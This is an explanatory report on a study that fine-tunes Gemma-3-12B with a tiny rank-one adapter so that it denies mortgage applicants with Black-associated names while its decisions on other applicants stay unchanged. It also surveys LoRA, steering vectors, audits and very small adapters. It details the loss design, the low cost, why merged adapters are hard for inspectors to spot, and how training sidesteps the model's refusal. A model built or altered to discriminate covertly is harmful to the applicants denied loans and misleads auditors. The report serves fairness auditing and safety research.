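# Installing a consistent bias in a language model with a few thousand trainable parameters

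## Background: low-rank adapters and tests for biased decisions

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers its developer set during training, and anyone who holds the weights can train them further. This further training, called fine-tuning, can turn a general model into a customer-service assistant or a reader of loan files, but it can also make a model treat people unequally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England started with a 12-billion-parameter open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter). They added 5,888 new parameters and trained only those until the model turned down mortgage applicants with Black-associated names. Their experiment combines a machine-learning method for retraining models that needs little computation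 with a method from labour economics for detecting discrimination.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-12B-IT, the Google model in the mortgage experiment, has 48 layers.

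*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer's layers pass information through the residual stream, a vector kept at each token position. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding its output. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

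A layer consists of an attention part and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. In a mortgage application, the name is near the top and the model answers at the end, so the name can affect the answer only if attention moves information about it there.

Four matrices do this work. The query projection turns the vector at the receiving position into a query, and the key projection turns the vector at every available position into a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that token gets. The value projection sets what information the token passes on, and attention adds up these values in proportion to their weights. The output projection converts the sum into a vector that the layer can add to the residual stream. In symbols, position i receives

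W_O Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j

where x_j is the vector at position j, a_ij is the weight that position i gives to it, and W_V and W_O are the value and output projections. A layer runs several such operations, or heads, side by side.

Elhage and colleagues point out that attention separately determines where information comes from, through the query and key projections, and what that information is, through the value and output projections. Tripathy and Buckmann put their adapter on the value projection of a single layer, which changes the information tokens pass on but leaves that layer's own attention pattern unchanged.

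After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

### Fine-tuning and the low-rank adapter

A pretrained-only model has learned only to continue text. Developers then usually give it instruction tuning, which teaches it to do what a user requests and to decline some requests. In this report, "base model" means the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, which in the mortgage experiment is the instruction-tuned Gemma. Many people instead use the term for the pretrained-only version.

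Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and it leaves its owner with a second model as large as the first. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, that meant another 350 gigabytes per task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a paper from Microsoft, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small addition to some of the matrices. The addition is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA for short. If W is a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

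W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the trainer picks, and α is a constant that scales the addition. Training changes only A and B, which hold r(d + k) numbers between them, against dk in W itself.

A reduces an input x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. At rank one, A is a single row and B a single column, so Ax is one number, which measures how strongly the input points in the direction of A. The adapter moves the output along the direction of B by an amount proportional to that number.

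Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is therefore zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model until the first training step.

BA has the same shape as W, so the owner can add it to W once and store the result. This is called merging, and the resulting file is a merged checkpoint. It has the same shape, size and speed as the original, with no separate part for an inspector to find. Although training may have set only a few thousand numbers, their product can change every entry of W. The owner can instead keep the adapter separate and compute its contribution as the model runs. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes the trade-off for companies that run many variants of one model. A merged adapter adds no computation per token but needs its own full copy of the weights, while unmerged adapters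 share one copy and add a little computation to every token.

Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3's query and value projections at rank four, which cut the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On two of their benchmarks, rank one did about as well as rank 64 when they adapted both projections. They did not expect such a low rank to be enough for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language absent from the original training.

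Researchers have disagreed about how adapters compare with full fine-tuning, as *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) recounts. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that the two methods performed equally well on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but that LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. A rule that depends on whether a name sounds Black or White presumably takes little of that capacity to learn.

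By 2026 LoRA was the usual way to fine-tune an open model by training only a small number of parameters. Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of models, sampled 20,834 model descriptions that mentioned exactly one method of this kind, and 98.4% of them mentioned LoRA (*Beyond LoRA*, 2026). The sample leaves out full fine-tunes, so this is not LoRA's share of all fine-tuned models. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that the library holds hundreds of thousands of adapters. Kliukovkin examined 7,051 of them and found that their median rank was 16 and that 1% of them accounted for 30% of the downloads, so a single popular adapter can reach many users.

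Making a LoRA adapter also takes little skill. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) shows that LoRA takes two extra commands with Hugging Face's software. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell LoRA fine-tuning as a managed service, according to *ALTO* (2026).

### Steering vectors

Researchers can also shift a model's behaviour without training any weights, by adding a fixed "steering vector" to its activations as it runs, usually to the residual stream at one layer. They often compute this vector from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Tripathy and Buckmann ran each mortgage application once with a Black-associated name and once with a White-associated one, recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, and averaged the differences over all pairs to get a vector μ. Steering replaces the residual stream h with h + sμ, where the size of s sets the strength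 of the push and its sign sets the direction, towards the "Black" or the "White" side. If this changes the model's decisions, the rest of the model can use the difference that μ represents.

Steering vectors and small adapters are closely related. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a rank-one adapter in one layer to fine-tune models to take risky bets or write insecure code, then tested whether the models would describe these habits correctly. When they replaced the adapter with a single trained steering vector, the share of correct self-descriptions stayed at 100% for risky bets and went from 85% to 87% for insecure code. A steering vector shifts the model's activations by the same amount for every applicant. A rank-one adapter also shifts them in a fixed direction, but by an amount that depends on the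 input. This difference matters for discrimination because the adapter can affect one applicant much more than another.

### From two scores to a decision

A language model produces text, and an audit needs a yes or a no. Tripathy and Buckmann told the model to answer "A" for approve or "B" for deny, and blocked every other token by setting its logit to minus infinity. What remains is a comparison of two scores. The decision margin is

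M = logit(A) − logit(B)

and the model approves when M is above zero. The same number gives the probability of approval, p = 1/(1 + e^−M), which is what the usual conversion of logits into probabilities (the softmax) comes to when only two tokens are left. A margin of zero means 50%.

The margin contains information that the decision alone does not. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the probability of approval drops from 98% to 73%, but the applicant still gets the loan. If it falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the probability drops only from 52.5% to 47.5%, but the applicant is refused. An audit that counts only approvals can therefore miss a large shift against one group or exaggerate a tiny one.

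Forcing a model to choose between two letters can give misleading results. The pretrained-only version of Gemma always scored "A" above "B", so it approved every application regardless of credit risk. Tripathy and Buckmann suspect that the letter A is more common in the training text. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two letters together held less than half of the total probability at the layers where steering had an effect. Comparing the letters still produced a decision, but the model had largely stopped answering with A or B, so they did not count the flipped decisions as reliable.

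### The paired-name audit

The test for discrimination is older than language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Earlier studies had sent Black and White actors to apply in person, but the actors differed in ways other than race and knew what the study was for. Using résumés avoids both problems. They picked names that were far more common in one group than the other in Massachusetts birth records, then dropped those that people in a street survey did not associate with that group, such as Maurice and Jerome. For most advertisements they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly chose which one in each pair would carry a Black-associated name.

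Résumés with White-associated names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-associated names. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap can be attributed to them. Employers treated the two groups equally for about 88% of the advertisements, mostly because they called nobody back. Of the remaining advertisements, 111 favoured the White-associated names and 46 favoured the Black-associated ones.

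Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare averages over different résumés, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. A paired-name audit of a language model allows a cleaner comparison, because the model can judge the same application under both names, with no memory of the first when it judges the second. Tripathy and Buckmann's audit used 15 names for each group and 1,500 pairs of applications matched on credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county.

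The main measure in such an audit is the approval gap, the difference between the two groups' approval rates. Only discordant pairs, where one application is approved and its twin denied, contribute to it. If w of the n pairs favour the White-associated name and b favour the Black-associated name, the gap is (w − b)/n. The gap can therefore be zero even when names affect decisions. If 10 of 100 pairs favour the White-associated name and 10 favour the Black-associated name, the name has changed the outcome in 20 pairs, but the gap is still zero. McNemar's test, the standard check for paired decisions, uses only the discordant pairs. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each discordant pair were equally likely to favour either name.

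Names are an imperfect stand-in for race. Bertrand and Mullainathan concede that some employers may not have noticed the race a name suggested. People with distinctive names also do not represent everyone in their group. A name may suggest social class as well, so Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had chosen it, and found little relationship.

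A model's passing an audit with one cue is also weak evidence that it would pass with another. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) left out names and varied the neighbourhood instead, giving the model real mortgage applications with the figures for either a minority or a mostly White census tract of similar relative income. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct denied 54.7% of the applications with Hispanic tracts in New York and 34.0% of the same applications with White tracts. The same model had treated the two groups alike in Tripathy and Buckmann's audit by name. The two studies also used different prompts and applications, so the cue may not fully explain the difference, but passing a paired-name audit clearly doesn't show that a model is fair in general.

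### Latent bias, installed bias and the bias term

A latent bias is an association with a group inside the model that could affect decisions but does not show in its ordinary outputs. The unmodified Gemma, for example, approved both groups at practically the same rate, but when Tripathy and Buckmann steered its activations for approved applicants with White-associated names towards the "Black" side in certain middle layers, nearly all the approvals turned into denials. An installed bias is a biased decision rule that appears in the outputs because of later training, and a paired-name audit with the right names should detect it. It may draw on an existing latent bias or be new, and an auditor cannot tell which from the approval gap alone.

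Engineers also use "bias" for a constant offset that has nothing to do with groups of people. A linear layer often computes Wx + b, where the vector b is the bias term. In the literature on small adapters, "bias-only" training means training these offsets and freezing the rest of the model. Hu and colleagues compare LoRA with this method, under the name BitFit, and use the term "bias vectors" for the offsets. Tripathy and Buckmann use "bias vector" for μ, the average difference between the two groups of prompts.

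## The mortgage experiment: a bias installed with 5,888 parameters

Tripathy and Buckmann expected that if a model held racial associations internally, training a very small part of it would be enough to bring them out in its decisions. They tested this in one experiment, which takes up a few paragraphs of a paper mostly about steering. Three months later, other researchers raised the same possibility, but only in theory. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), a study of how models represent a user's competence, found that demographic details could shift this representation even when tests of the model's outputs showed little effect. It suggested that fine-tuning might bring such latent biases to the surface.

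Their paper is a first version, dated 13 May 2026. A footnote on the title page calls it a preliminary draft and attributes its views to the two authors, not to the Bank of England.

### Gemma's decisions before training

Each synthetic application is a short form with six entries: the applicant's name, credit score bracket, annual income, requested loan amount, loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and county. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert mortgage underwriter and asks for only an A or a B. Tripathy and Buckmann gave the form no entry for race, so the two copies of each application differ only in the name, which comes from one of the two lists of 15.

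Across 1,500 pairs of applications, Gemma-3-12B-IT approved 409 with White-associated names (27.27%) and 407 with Black-associated names (27.13%). The two copies received different decisions in 22 pairs. The model approved only the copy with the White-associated name in 12 of these and only the copy with the Black-associated name in 10, a difference easily explained by chance. The decision margins were also practically equal after Tripathy and Buckmann controlled for the other entries on the form.

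Gemma also used the credit information sensibly. Its average decision margin was negative for applicants with low credit scores and rose steadily from a score of about 600, as did the approval rate. When Tripathy and Buckmann asked for a rating from 0 to 9 instead of a letter, the ratings also rose with the credit score. They could not check whether Gemma approved the right people, because the applicants were invented and there were no loan outcomes to compare with its decisions. But Gemma was clearly assessing applicants somewhat as an underwriter would, and the later training used these decisions as the standard for treating applicants with White-associated names.

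Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the other two models in the paper, also treated the groups about equally. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reported a different result, using data from real loan applications and signalling race either explicitly or through the borrower's name and location. Several generations of language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and the disparities were larger for riskier loans. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different models, data and prompts. But Gemma's equal treatment was found in one model with one very short form, so it should not be expected of language models in general.

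The base model showed almost no gap between the groups before fine-tuning, so nearly all of any later gap must come from the training. If it had already favoured one group, an auditor would have to separate the bias that training installed from the bias that was there before.

### The adapter

Tripathy and Buckmann added a rank-one adapter to the value projection of the 37th of Gemma's 48 layers and froze the rest of the model. The adapter has 5,888 trainable parameters, one for each input and each output of the value projection matrix. That is about one in two million of the model's parameters.

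This is a very restricted use of LoRA. Engineers usually put adapters in all the layers, give them a higher rank, and often adapt the query and key projections too. Tripathy and Buckmann chose a minimal setup to see whether a small change would be enough.

Because the adapter is at the 37th layer, the first 36 layers run exactly as they did before training, and the 37th receives the same vectors as in the unmodified model. The adapter can make the model treat two applicants differently because of their names only if those vectors already encode the difference between the names. It can change only the 37th layer's output, which the last 11 layers then process with their original weights.

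Tripathy and Buckmann don't explain why they chose the 37th layer, which lies well beyond the middle layers in which steering changed Gemma's decisions. They also don't say whether they tried other layers first. If they chose this one in advance and it worked, many other layers would probably work too, but the result would be much weaker evidence of that if they chose it after several others had failed.

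### The two parts of the loss

Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from what the trainer wants. Tripathy and Buckmann trained the adapter to minimise

L = a + 8b

where

a = the average of −ln(1 − p) over the applications with Black-associated names

b = the average of (q − q₀)² over the applications with White-associated names

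Here p is the tuned model's probability of approving an applicant with a Black-associated name, q is its probability of approving an applicant with a White-associated name, and q₀ is the base model's probability of approving that second applicant.

The first part, a binary cross-entropy, is smallest when p is zero. An applicant with a 2% probability of approval adds 0.02 to the sum before averaging, while one at 50% adds 0.69 and one at 98% adds 3.9. This penalty does not depend on credit quality. If an applicant's name is on the Black-associated list, the model should refuse them as firmly with an excellent credit score and a small loan as with a poor score. The rule is therefore cruder than the discrimination that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, who called back some applicants from both groups but fewer from one.

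With the first part alone, the model could reach a very low loss without discriminating, by denying every application. This would also be easier to learn than discriminating, since Gemma already denied nearly three quarters of applications and the adapter would only need to push the rest in the same direction. The second part raises the loss for this solution by penalising any change in how the model treats White-associated names.

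An example with invented numbers shows why the weight of eight matters. Suppose that the base model gives 27% of applicants in each group a 98% probability of approval and gives everyone else a 2% probability. The loss for three possible outcomes would be:

| Outcome of training | a | b | a + b | a + 8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the base model | 1.07 | 0 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| The model refuses everyone | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 2.08 |
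| The model refuses only applicants with Black-associated names | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The selective rule has the lowest loss under either weighting. But if the two parts counted equally, general refusal would cut the loss by about three quarters, and training could easily settle on it. With a weight of eight, general refusal gives a higher loss than leaving the model unchanged.

The two parts also take effect at different times. At the start the adapter adds nothing, so q equals q₀ for every application and the second part is zero. The first updates therefore come entirely from the first part, and mostly from Black-associated applications that the base model would have approved. The first part's pull on an application's decision margin is proportional to the probability of approval, so it is 49 times as strong at 98% as at 2%. Because the two copies of an application differ only in the name,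 their vectors inside the model point in nearly the same direction, and an update that lowers approval for one tends to lower it for the other. As approval falls for the White-associated copy, the second part grows and pushes it back up. The adapter can satisfy both parts only by responding to whatever distinguishes the names.

Tripathy and Buckmann compare the approval probability for each White-associated application with its probability before tuning. This is stricter than keeping the group's average approval rate constant, because a model could keep the same average while approving different people. If the training works as intended, the model still approves White applicants with good credit and rejects those with poor credit, so a lender who tested it only on applicants with White-associated names would see it behave much as before.

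Fine-tuning can install the bias without the model agreeing to discriminate. When Tripathy and Buckmann asked Gemma outright to deny mortgage applications from Black applicants, it refused and described the goal as discriminatory. Fine-tuning includes no such request. The model reads ordinary mortgage forms, and the training procedure changes the adapter's parameters so that the letter B scores higher than the letter A for certain names. A safeguard that depends on the model recognising a harmful instruction is therefore not triggered.

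### Training, test and cost

The training set had 500 pairs of applications. Tripathy and Buckmann trained for nine epochs, or passes through the whole set, and saved a copy of the model after each. They tested every copy on another 500 pairs, which had different names and different combinations of credit score, income and the other entries. They ran the whole procedure three times with different random seeds, which fix random choices in training such as the adapter's starting numbers. This makes the result less likely to depend on a lucky start.

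Changing the names for the test is the most important part of this design. With only 15 names on each list, the adapter might have learned to react only to those particular names, in which case the bias would not affect a Black applicant with any other name. If the model also refuses Black applicants whose names were not in the training set, it must have learned something that those names share with the training names. That could be an association with race, or something that often goes with race, such as a typical spelling or an association with social class.

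How well the results generalize to other names depends on how many names the test used, which Tripathy and Buckmann do not report for this experiment. In their search for prompts that would make Gemma discriminate, they held out 40% of each list, or six of 15 names. If they split the names the same way for the adapter, the 500 test pairs reused the same six Black-associated names. Such a test can measure precisely how the model treats those six names across many incomes and credit scores, but it is much weaker evidence about the thousands of other names that people associate with Black Americans.

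Tripathy and Buckmann put the cost at less than a dollar of GPU compute. They do not say whether this covers one run or all three, but the figure is plausible either way. Nine passes through 1,000 forms of about a hundred tokens each come to roughly a million tokens, which is little work for a rented GPU that can hold a 12-billion-parameter model.

The experiment was cheap more because the forms were short and the training set was small than because the adapter was small. The whole model has to process every application, no matter how few parameters are being trained. Freezing the model's weights saves a good deal of memory, and it saves some computation because training has to trace errors back only to the 37th layer. But a somewhat larger adapter in the same place would have cost about the same. At this price, almost anyone with access to the weights could afford such an experiment, but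 the price doesn't show how small the adapter could have been.

### The outcome

Tripathy and Buckmann present the result as a chart of approval rates over the course of training, with separate lines for White-associated and Black-associated names in each of the three runs. They describe the fine-tuning as "highly effective" but give no approval rates in the text. They report the number of discordant pairs for the base model but not for the tuned models, and they give no range of uncertainty around the lines. The text therefore supports the claim that the method worked in their test, but readers can't tell from it how many creditworthy applicants with Black-associated names still got a loan after nine epochs, or how closely approvals of White-associated names stayed at their earlier level.

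On the 1,500 pairs from the original audit, an adapter that fully minimised the loss would keep the 409 approvals for White-associated names and remove all 407 approvals for Black-associated names. The approval gap would rise from 0.13 to 27.27 percentage points. The number of discordant pairs would rise from 22 to 409, all favouring the White-associated name.

A gap of only 27 points would mean that no applicant with a Black-associated name got a loan. The gap cannot be larger than the approval rate for White-associated names, and Gemma approved few people of either group. This limit matters when comparing the result with a bias in a model that approves more applicants. The baseline also varies with the sample. Among the 100 pairs that Tripathy and Buckmann drew for their steering tests, Gemma approved 32 applicants with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. The 500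 pairs in the adapter test may have had a somewhat different starting rate.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that, for less than a dollar, someone can "overwrite" the fairness guardrails that developers build into their models. The practical point is sound, since a model that had treated the groups equally stopped doing so. But "overwrite" implies more than the experiment can establish. Gemma's original weights were still intact, so removing the unmerged adapter would restore the original model and its equal approval rates. The chart also can't show whether the adapter undid a restraint that instruction tuning had placed on an existing bias, as Tripathy and Buckmann believe, or added a new rule.

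### Missing comparisons

Tripathy and Buckmann report only one adapter design and do not compare the 37th layer with any other, rank one with a higher rank, or the value projection with other matrices. Their adapter worked with 5,888 parameters, but a smaller one might have worked too. They also report no adapters for Qwen or Llama. Those two models had passed the same audit by name, but steering affected them differently from Gemma, so it is hard to predict how they would respond to the same training.

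Another useful comparison would be an adapter trained to favour one arbitrary set of names over another, with both sets drawn from the same racial group. If the arbitrary rule took much longer to learn, or failed on new names, that would suggest that the racial rule had drawn on something the model had already learned. Tripathy and Buckmann used names from a single group to check their steering results, but report no such check for the adapter. They also do not report training in the opposite direction, with White-associated names as the target.

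It is also unclear how the tuned model behaves outside the forced choice between A and B. The loss uses only the relative scores of the two letters, so it would be the same even if the adapter had made some third answer far more likely than either. For the steering experiments, Tripathy and Buckmann measured the two letters' share of the total probability, and they discounted the results for Llama because that share was too low. They don't report the share for the adapter. The experiment does not show whether the bias would carry over if a lender let the model write a paragraph explaining its decision.

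Finally, they report no test of Gemma's general abilities after training. The adapter acts on every token, even in texts unrelated to loans, but the loss covered only mortgage applications. Its second part protected only the model's treatment of White-associated names on those applications. The side effects may well be slight with such a small adapter, but that is a guess until someone measures them. Their size matters because users would notice that something had changed if the model's other answers were clearly worse, but would have little reason to look if it still wrote, summarised and calculated as well as before.

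## How to count trainable parameters, and how few are enough

A low-rank adapter of rank r has r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters, where d_in and d_out are the input and output dimensions of the adapted matrix.

### The arithmetic of the mortgage adapter

The value projection reads from the residual stream, so d_in is the width of that stream. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a 48-layer Gemma 3 model lists a width of 3,840 and eight key-value heads. The value projection returns one vector per head. The default length of that vector is 256 in the *gemma3 configuration* documentation for EasyDeL, an independent software library, so d_out = 8 × 256 = 2,048.

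The default alone would be weak evidence, because head sizes differ within the Gemma 3 family. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog, prints the structure of two other sizes, and the heads have 256 numbers in the 1-billion-parameter model but 128 in the 27-billion one. For the 12-billion model, the total that Tripathy and Buckmann report settles the matter, since only a head size of 256 reproduces it:

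1 × (3,840 + 2,048) = 5,888

Gemma ran in a format that uses two bytes per number. At that precision, the adapter takes up 11,776 bytes and the model about 24 gigabytes.

Only 5,887 of the adapter's 5,888 parameters are independent, because doubling every number in A and halving every number in B leaves the product BA unchanged. An adapter of rank r has r² redundant parameters, a negligible number for adapters of ordinary size. Researchers ignore this redundancy and count all the numbers that training can change.

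### Few trained numbers, many changed weights

The value matrix has 3,840 × 2,048 = 7,864,320 entries. When the owner merges a rank-one adapter, the entry in row i and column j changes by

α b_i a_j

where b_i is the i-th number in B and a_j is the j-th number in A. This product is zero only if one of the two numbers is zero, and training rarely leaves an exact zero in either. Merging can therefore alter every entry of the matrix, about 1,336 weights for each trained number. Across the whole model, the merged checkpoint can differ from the original in one weight out of every 1,500.

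Some of these changes may be lost to rounding. The two-byte format keeps only two or three significant digits, so it drops any change smaller than about 0.2% of an entry's value. The number of entries that differ after rounding depends on how large the trained numbers have become.

The changed entries also cannot vary independently, because every row of the change is a multiple of A and every column is a multiple of B. Training adjusts only 5,888 parameters, but up to 7,864,320 weights in the merged checkpoint can differ from the original, so it would be wrong to say that only 5,888 of its weights had changed.

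### Adapters smaller than the width of the model

Ordinary LoRA needs at least d_in + d_out parameters per matrix, and a steering vector needs one parameter for each dimension of the residual stream. Two newer kinds of adapter, LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA, avoid both limits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes LoRA-XS and introduces TinyLoRA.

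Both start from the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece reads one input direction, writes one output direction and has a strength, known as its singular value. LoRA-XS takes the r strongest pieces of the frozen matrix W and trains only a small matrix R that recombines them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

The columns of V are the input directions of those pieces, the columns of U are their output directions, and Σ contains their strengths. R has r rows and r columns, so LoRA-XS trains r² numbers per matrix, however wide the model is. At rank one, R is a single number that can only make the strongest piece of W stronger or weaker.

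TinyLoRA goes further by not training R directly. It builds R from fixed random matrices P_1 to P_u:

R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + … + v_uP_u

Only the u coefficients v are trainable, and many matrices can share them. If every adapted matrix uses the same coefficients, the adapter has u trainable parameters in total, and u can be as small as one.

LoRA learns which direction to read and which to write, and this takes thousands of numbers. LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA train fewer parameters because they compute their directions from W. Anyone with the base model can recompute these directions, and a short random seed is enough to regenerate the matrices P. None of this counts as trainable, so a parameter count is not very informative without a description of what the trainer fixed in advance.

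The table applies these formulas to the language part of Gemma-3-12B. "All seven matrices" means the query, key, value and output projections in attention and the gate, up and down projections in the MLP. With 48 layers, that makes 336 matrices.

| Addition to Gemma-3-12B | Trainable parameters | Existing weights that merging can change |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector in one layer | 3,840 | none |
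| Steering vector in every layer | 184,320 | none |
| Rank one, value projection of one layer | 5,888 | 7.9 million |
| Rank one, value projection of every layer | 282,624 | 377 million |
| Rank one, all seven matrices of every layer | 4,091,904 | 10.8 billion |
| LoRA-XS at rank one, all seven matrices of every layer | 336 | 10.8 billion |
| TinyLoRA, all seven matrices of every layer, shared coefficients | 1 or more | 10.8 billion |

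The steering vectors are added as an extra part, so they change no existing weights. In Ji's printouts, Gemma 3's language layers have no bias terms into which an owner could fold a constant vector. TinyLoRA, by contrast, can train just a single number, but merging it into the model can change nearly every weight.

### Thirteen parameters and a mathematics test

Morris and colleagues tested how small an adapter could be and still improve a model's mathematics. Their main test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. They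 used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with four solutions per problem.

The untrained model solved 76% of the test problems. With 13 trainable parameters, which fit into 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised this to 91% and supervised training to 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%. Training a single parameter with reinforcement learning added about four points. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

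The untrained model starts at 76% on GSM8K in one set of results, but at 88.2% in a second set that covers a wider group of mathematics tests. In the second set, training 13 parameters raises the GSM8K score to only 91.8%. Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% baseline from earlier work, so the two evaluations probably differ in how they prompt the model or mark its answers. If so, part of the 15-point gain in the first set came from correcting something superficial.

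On harder problems, the gain was larger and harder to explain in this way. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. For the 3-billion-parameter version of the same model, training 16 parameters gave less than a third. Across the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come close to their best performance.

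Morris and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which concerns the difference between the training methods. A worked solution contains many details unrelated to whether it is right, such as its wording and layout, and a model trained on it with supervised learning has to store them all because nothing marks which ones matter. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is whether each solution was correct, which is at most one bit per solution. The model also writes new solutions each time, so accidental details tend to cancel out while whatever leads to correct answers accumulates, and a small adapter has room to store what accumulates.

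The other explanation, for why 13 trained parameters can be enough at all, is that the model may already have the knowledge it needs and have to change only its style, for example by writing longer solutions. That would fit the differences between model families. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Both explanations are hypotheses, and the researchers did not test either one separately.

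### Other tests of very small adapters

Training methods other than reinforcement learning can also have a large effect with few parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained randomly chosen parameters in pretrained-only models. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained-only model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

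As the number of trainable parameters increased, the share of the gap recovered fitted a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening. This held across several types of task and families of model. These parameter counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters might recover as much with fewer. Most of the parameters seem to go towards the last part of the improvement, since recovering 95% of the gap can take a hundred times as many as recovering half.

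Bias-only adaptation, which trains only constant offsets, uses more parameters but is simpler. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze every weight and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer. These vectors add about 0.0016% to the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. They raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as full fine-tuning.

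Steering vectors did less well on the pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B, where they reached 70.4%, compared with 74.2% for a rank-four LoRA and 76.5% for full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to its finer control over what it adds to the residual stream.

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, EPFL, November 2026) repeated this comparison on a much larger scale, with 18 models and 17 tasks. Training one vector per layer gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a rank-eight LoRA and 62.0% for the base models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors had about 40,000 parameters in total and the LoRA had 9.2 million.

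TinyLoRA has had two further tests. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (October 2026) applied it to ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, in 2,098 training runs. Because TinyLoRA has so few parameters to set, they could replace gradient-based training with a guided search. Their program tries some values for the parameters, counts how many problems the language model solves with them, and fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose the next values.

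With four parameters or fewer, this search matched or beat GRPO using about 30% of the computation. The advantage was mostly limited to Qwen. With two parameters, the search beat GRPO on GSM8K by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but by no more than 0.2 points for the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models. The small-adapter results therefore hold for more than one training method, though they may depend heavily on the model.

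All but two of these studies tested only, or almost only, mathematics. Donoway and colleagues covered several domains, and Gröger and colleagues covered general knowledge and reasoning. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (Tcheng and Zhu, November 2026) examined a habit instead of a skill. Tcheng and Zhu trained TinyLoRA adapters of 8 to 384 parameters on a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm, to make the arm carry objects higher. One adapter with 256 parameters raised the carrying height by 120 and 135 millimetres on its two training tasks, while the arm still completed 92% of its attempts. On a task it was not trained on, the height rose by 74 millimetres.

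The arm's success rate on the eight tasks outside the training set fell from 96% to 24%. An adapter with eight parameters, trained with GRPO, raised the arm by about 4 millimetres but still cut success on those tasks to 64%. When Tcheng and Zhu compared GRPO adapters at an equal success rate of 90%, the adapter with 256 parameters raised the arm by about 36 millimetres, compared with about 3 for the one with eight.

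Training few parameters does not guarantee small side effects. It may make them worse, because a handful of numbers shared across dozens of matrices cannot change one behaviour without changing others. The mortgage adapter changes only one matrix and has thousands of numbers to set the directions of that change, so its side effects may be milder, but Tripathy and Buckmann did not measure them.

### Which parameters matter

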